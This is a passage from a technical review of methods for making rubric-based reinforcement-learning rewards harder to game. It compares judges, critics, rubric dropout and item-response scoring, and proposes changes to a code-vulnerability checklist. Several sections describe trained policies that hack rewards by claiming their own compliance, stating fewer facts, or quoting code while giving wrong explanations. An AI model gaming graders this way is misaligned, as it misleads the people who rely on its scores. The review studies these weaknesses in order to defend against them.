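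Yang and colleagues then trained three policies with GRPO, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Some margins were small, as on AlpacaEval 2.0, where Qwen3-4B's length-corrected score was 42.43% with RubricArmor and 42.15% with the best alternative. These scores measure the trained policies' performance, so they are only indirect evidence that the repairs reduced reward hacking. The method also depends on its quality judge, whose mistakes can end up in the rubric.

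### Judges that run programs

Language models are poor at counting. One test prompt in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) required the letter *p* at least 15 times. One response had 16 and the other 13. A judge that only read the responses preferred the wrong one in all three repeats, whichever came first. Liu and Wang's own judge, ReVeR, counted the letters with a short Python program and chose correctly all six times.

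ReVeR runs a program only when a criterion is mechanical, such as a word limit or a forbidden term. It still judges relevance and the quality of reasoning by reading. Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against ReVeR and against Rubric-ARM, a judge without tools:

| Policy | IFEval, strict | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | IFEval responses that claim compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.1 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 1 of 541 |
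| Trained against Rubric-ARM | 63.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 56 of 541 |
| Trained against ReVeR | 76.0 | 55.6 | 56.0 | at most 2 of 541 |

IFEval and MulDimIF test whether a response follows instructions, while Arena-Hard measures a judge's preference. The policy trained against Rubric-ARM improved on Arena-Hard but got worse at following instructions, and it had learned to vouch for its own responses. A program that counts words is unaffected by such claims, which probably explains part of the difference. But the tools may not explain all of it, because the two judges also differ in size, training and rubrics, and Rubric-ARM compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each one.

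Liu and Wang also trained ReVeR's rubric writer to produce rubrics that pick the preferred response more often. Its average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but on instruction-following prompts its agreement with experts' rubrics fell from an F1 score of 46.3 to 38.1. The rubrics replaced explicit requirements with general qualities such as accuracy. A rubric writer trained this way on code could start to write "explains the flaw clearly" instead of "identifies the missing length check", which would make surface matching easier.

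### Judges that can reject a rubric

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained a judge to ignore misleading rubrics. They started with pairs of responses where the better one was known. For each pair, a model wrote 16 rubrics, and they measured how far each rubric moved the judge towards or away from the right choice. They kept the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair, and used these to train a rubric writer and a judge. Before choosing a response, the judge labels the rubric helpful or misleading. If it labels the rubric misleading, the system asks it to choose again without the rubric.

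In a preliminary test on 300 hard pairs, a judge based on Qwen3-8B picked the better response 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. The gap between good and bad rubrics is partly a result of how they were rated, since GPT-5 had scored them by how well they separated the better response from the worse.

The full method raised the Qwen3-8B judge's average over four benchmarks from 74.7% to 78.5%, about the same as an ordinary judge scored with rubrics from a model four times larger. For a judge based on Tulu 3 8B, the average rose from 55.0% to 58.3%, far below the 70.4% it reached with the larger model's rubrics. A sceptical judge therefore did not make up for poor criteria when the model writing them was weak.

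### A critic and an outside check

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) replaces the fixed list of criteria with a critic, a second model that reads each response and names one likely mistake in it. An external validator checks that point, and the response counts as bad if the critic is right and good otherwise. Training updates both models, so the critic gets better at finding mistakes as the policy gets better at avoiding them.

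The logic is that a response meets every requirement only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

whether all criteria pass = min over criteria *c* of *R*(*c*),

where *R*(*c*) is 1 if the response satisfies *c* and 0 otherwise. A perfect critic would always find the minimum, and one check would do the work of hundreds.

Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator checked claims in them against Wikipedia. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 5.7 times as many checks. In a second experiment, the models wrote programs and the critic proposed test cases. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average over several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training against a fixed set of tests.

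Two ablations on biographies written by Qwen3-4B show that the method depends on both the validator's answers and updates to the critic. When the validator gave random answers, the share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. When the critic was never updated, the share reached 82.5%, slightly above the full method's 81.7%, but the policy achieved this by stating less. It averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the full method averaged 21.6.

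### Dropping criteria at random

Some shortcuts raise a model's reward only because the same criterion is there at every training step. For example, a model that opens every answer with a tidy summary will satisfy "well organised" on every prompt. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore leave out a random part of the rubric each time a prompt comes up. They drop the same criteria for all responses to the prompt, because otherwise GRPO would be comparing scores based on different criteria.

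The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same models on other benchmarks. The table shows the average scores Claude gave over training steps 400–600, with about half the criteria dropped.

| Policy | HealthBench-Hard, full rubric | HealthBench-Hard, dropout | ResearchQA, full rubric | ResearchQA, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
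| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best. At 60%, the 8B policy's medical score fell to 27.7, below the run without dropout.

The 8B policies reached nearly the same peak with and without dropout, and dropout only slowed the decline that followed. Someone who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout. Reward hacking also continued. On ResearchQA, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%, which is still high.

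The medical result for the 4B policy, the largest gain on HealthBench-Hard, is uncertain. Yang and colleagues ran that setting twice, and the second run scored 23.1, no better than the full rubric's 23.2. They ran most other settings only once. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is larger than the difference between the two runs, so I trust it more.

Ordinary dropout works less well when a rubric repeats a requirement in different words. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Block dropout removes similar criteria together, which raises the chance of losing all three to 50%. It added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to Claude's scores, though the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weak second run. In the first runs of the same two settings, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

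### Grading criteria like exam questions

Adding up marks treats two responses as equal if they earn the same total from different criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from the design of exams. Their Rubric Response Theory gives each criterion a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the criterion separates good responses from bad ones. A response of quality *z* satisfies the criterion with probability

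P(pass) = Φ(*a*(*z* − *b*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the wording of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from the judge's verdicts during training. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains which criteria the response passed and failed, given a normal distribution of quality.

With Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the average share of satisfied criteria by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each setting was run only once. The reduction in judging looks more dependable. The same model can pick the most informative criteria to judge, and with only half of the criteria judged, Qwen3.5-4B scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them judged.

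It is doubtful that giving extra weight to informative criteria reduces reward hacking. POW3R, a simpler method, gives more weight to criteria on which the responses differ. It beat ordinary GRPO by about 0.9 points in tests by Yazdani and colleagues, but GPT-5.5 provided the rewards and apparently the test scores too. In the dropout experiments, where Claude graded the results independently, POW3R scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 28.2 for ordinary GRPO. Yang and colleagues suggest that responses may differ most on the criteria the policy is learning to game.

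### The wrong explanation under each remedy

The response that quotes `strcpy(buf, name)` correctly but attributes the bug to a null pointer scores 0.6 with a careful judge and 1.0 with a judge that matches only surface wording. The table gives each method's likely effect on this score.

| Method | Careful judge (now 0.6) | Surface-matching judge (now 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive splitting | Keeps its evidence marks | Loses marks in some cases |
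| RubricArmor | No change | Loses marks if the quality judge sees the wrong cause |
| ReVeR | No change | No change |
| C2 | No change | No change |
| RLAC | Fails, if a validator can test the cause | Fails, if a validator can test the cause |
| Rubric Dropout | No change | No change |
| Rubric Response Theory | Could rank higher than now | No help |

Splitting would turn "explains the missing length check" into narrower criteria such as "states that nothing limits the length of `name`" and "states that the copy runs past the end of `buf`". A judge would be less likely to confuse the first of these with a missing null check. It would also be less likely to pass a response that covers only half of a compound criterion, which was the most common error in the medical runs. But Shen and colleagues' rule splits a criterion only if more than two of eight samples satisfy it, so the reasoning criterion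 for a hard flaw would rarely be split.

RubricArmor searches only for bad responses that earn full marks. With a careful judge, the null-pointer response doesn't earn full marks, so the loop would ignore it. It would instead find a response that earns 1.0 despite following the correct explanation with a false claim about `printf`. The quality judge would need the source code to detect the false claim.

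The quoted line exists, and ReVeR's programs could confirm that. C2 protects against a faulty checklist, such as one that names the wrong snippet, but here the checklist is correct and the error is in the explanation. C2's judge would also have to make one decision about the checklist for all eight responses, for the same reason that dropout removes the same criteria for a whole group.

RLAC comes closest to a solution. A critic could pick out the claim that a null `name` causes the overflow, and a validator could test it by calling `greet(NULL)`. No overflow would occur, so the response would fail, however convincing it sounded. The kernel driver case is much harder to test, because the validator would have to disconnect a device at the right moment. The policy might also learn to write vague explanations such as "unsafe copy", which give a critic little to disprove, much as the biography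 writer learned to state fewer facts.

Rubric Dropout always keeps at least three criteria, so it would have no effect on a checklist with three dimensions. Relaxing this minimum could do harm, because whenever the reasoning marks were dropped, the null-pointer response would score 0.6 and a correct explanation without a quotation would score 0.4.

Rubric Response Theory assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality, and a correct quotation with a wrong cause is a case where they don't. Suppose the citation is easy (*b* = −1), the verdict average (*b* = 0) and the explanation hard (*b* = 1), and that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Treating each dimension as passed or failed gives these rewards:

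| Response | Checklist now | Equal discrimination (*a* = 1) | Reasoning discriminates more (*a* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right type, exact line, wrong cause | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Right type, no code, right cause | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

With equal discrimination the order reverses, because the model assigns a low probability to a response failing the easy item and passing the hard one. The original order returns if the network learns that reasoning is the more informative dimension. But the network learns from the judge's verdicts, so a judge that gives reasoning marks for quotations would train it incorrectly.

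### Four changes to the code checklist

The changes below are proposals. Their predicted effects are based on the scoring rules and related experiments, not on training runs that included the changes.

**With access to the code**, the judge could determine that the line above `strcpy` rules out a null pointer and that the claim about `printf` is false. The rubric would also need to deduct points for false claims. With eight responses per example, the judge would have to read roughly 16,000 more tokens per example, or 250 million for one pass through Li and colleagues' training set. The judge might also credit a response with analysis that the judge did itself. Grading the same hand-checked responses with and without the code would show whether access to it prevents more grading errors than it causes.

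A program could check quotations by string match, ignoring differences in spacing. It would test whether a quoted line occurs in the source and matches the checklist's snippet. This would take little compute and remove the judge's errors from the evidence marks. It would also catch a response that quotes a line found only in the patch. VulAgentRL already scores citations with a program. However, a program would reject some fair paraphrases that the present rubric accepts. The null-pointer response would keep its 0.2, because its quotation is exact.

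**Pay for evidence only when the reasoning passes.** The formula would become

reward = 0.4 × verdict + 0.4 × reasoning + 0.2 × evidence × *g*,

where *g* is 1 if the reasoning is fully correct and 0 otherwise. The verdict gate stays as it is. With a careful judge, the responses to the greeting function would score as follows:

| Response | Now | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow, exact line, missing length check explained | 1.0 | 1.0 |
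| Overflow, no code cited, missing length check explained | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Overflow, exact line, "unsafe copy" | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Overflow, exact line, null pointer blamed | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Overflow and nothing else | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "Safe" | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The null-pointer response's score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and it earns no credit for its quotation. "Unsafe copy" and a full explanation no longer receive the same score. A policy whose answers are either complete or fail the gate would now need more than 57% of them to be complete, instead of 71%, to outscore a policy that always blames the null pointer.

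The effect within a GRPO group is smaller. If each of the other seven responses either is complete or fails the gate, training would discourage the null-pointer response once five of those seven are complete, instead of the current six. If the null-pointer response is the only one to pass the gate, its advantage stays at 2.65.

This change does nothing about surface matching, and it makes the judge's errors affect the reward more. If the judge wrongly accepted the null-pointer explanation, it would add 0.6 to the reward instead of 0.4, and if it wrongly rejected a good explanation, it would take away 0.6. The policy would also lose the small reward for finding the right line before it can explain the flaw. That reward may be useful early in training, given how much VulAgentRL gained from rewarding citations alone. A milder version would multiply the evidence marks by the reasoning grade,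 so that "unsafe copy" gets 0.7.

The training program could pair each response to the vulnerable code with one to the fixed code and give both the lower of the two scores. A policy that lists the same flaws for both versions would then always score −0.4, because it would either miss the flaw in the first or report it in the second. Always answering "safe" would also score −0.4, and only correct answers for both versions could score 1.0.

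This might catch the null-pointer response indirectly. The fix to the greeting function adds a length check and leaves the null check unchanged, so a policy that really based its verdict on the null pointer should give the same verdict on both versions. A policy that has learned to look for `strlen` near `strcpy` could still get both verdicts right with a wrong explanation. To catch that, the judge would have to check whether the reason given for the new code being safe addresses the reason given for the old code being unsafe.

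Li and colleagues tried scheduling the two versions together in training, which helped a little but changed only the order of the examples, not the reward. A reward given only when both responses in a pair are good would be harder to earn. After supervised training, their model got only about 15% of pairs right, so many groups would contain no successes and the policy would learn nothing from them. A good response could also lose its reward because its partner was bad. Adding a small bonus for consistent pairs to the existing reward would avoid most of these problems, but it would still partly reward the shortcuts.
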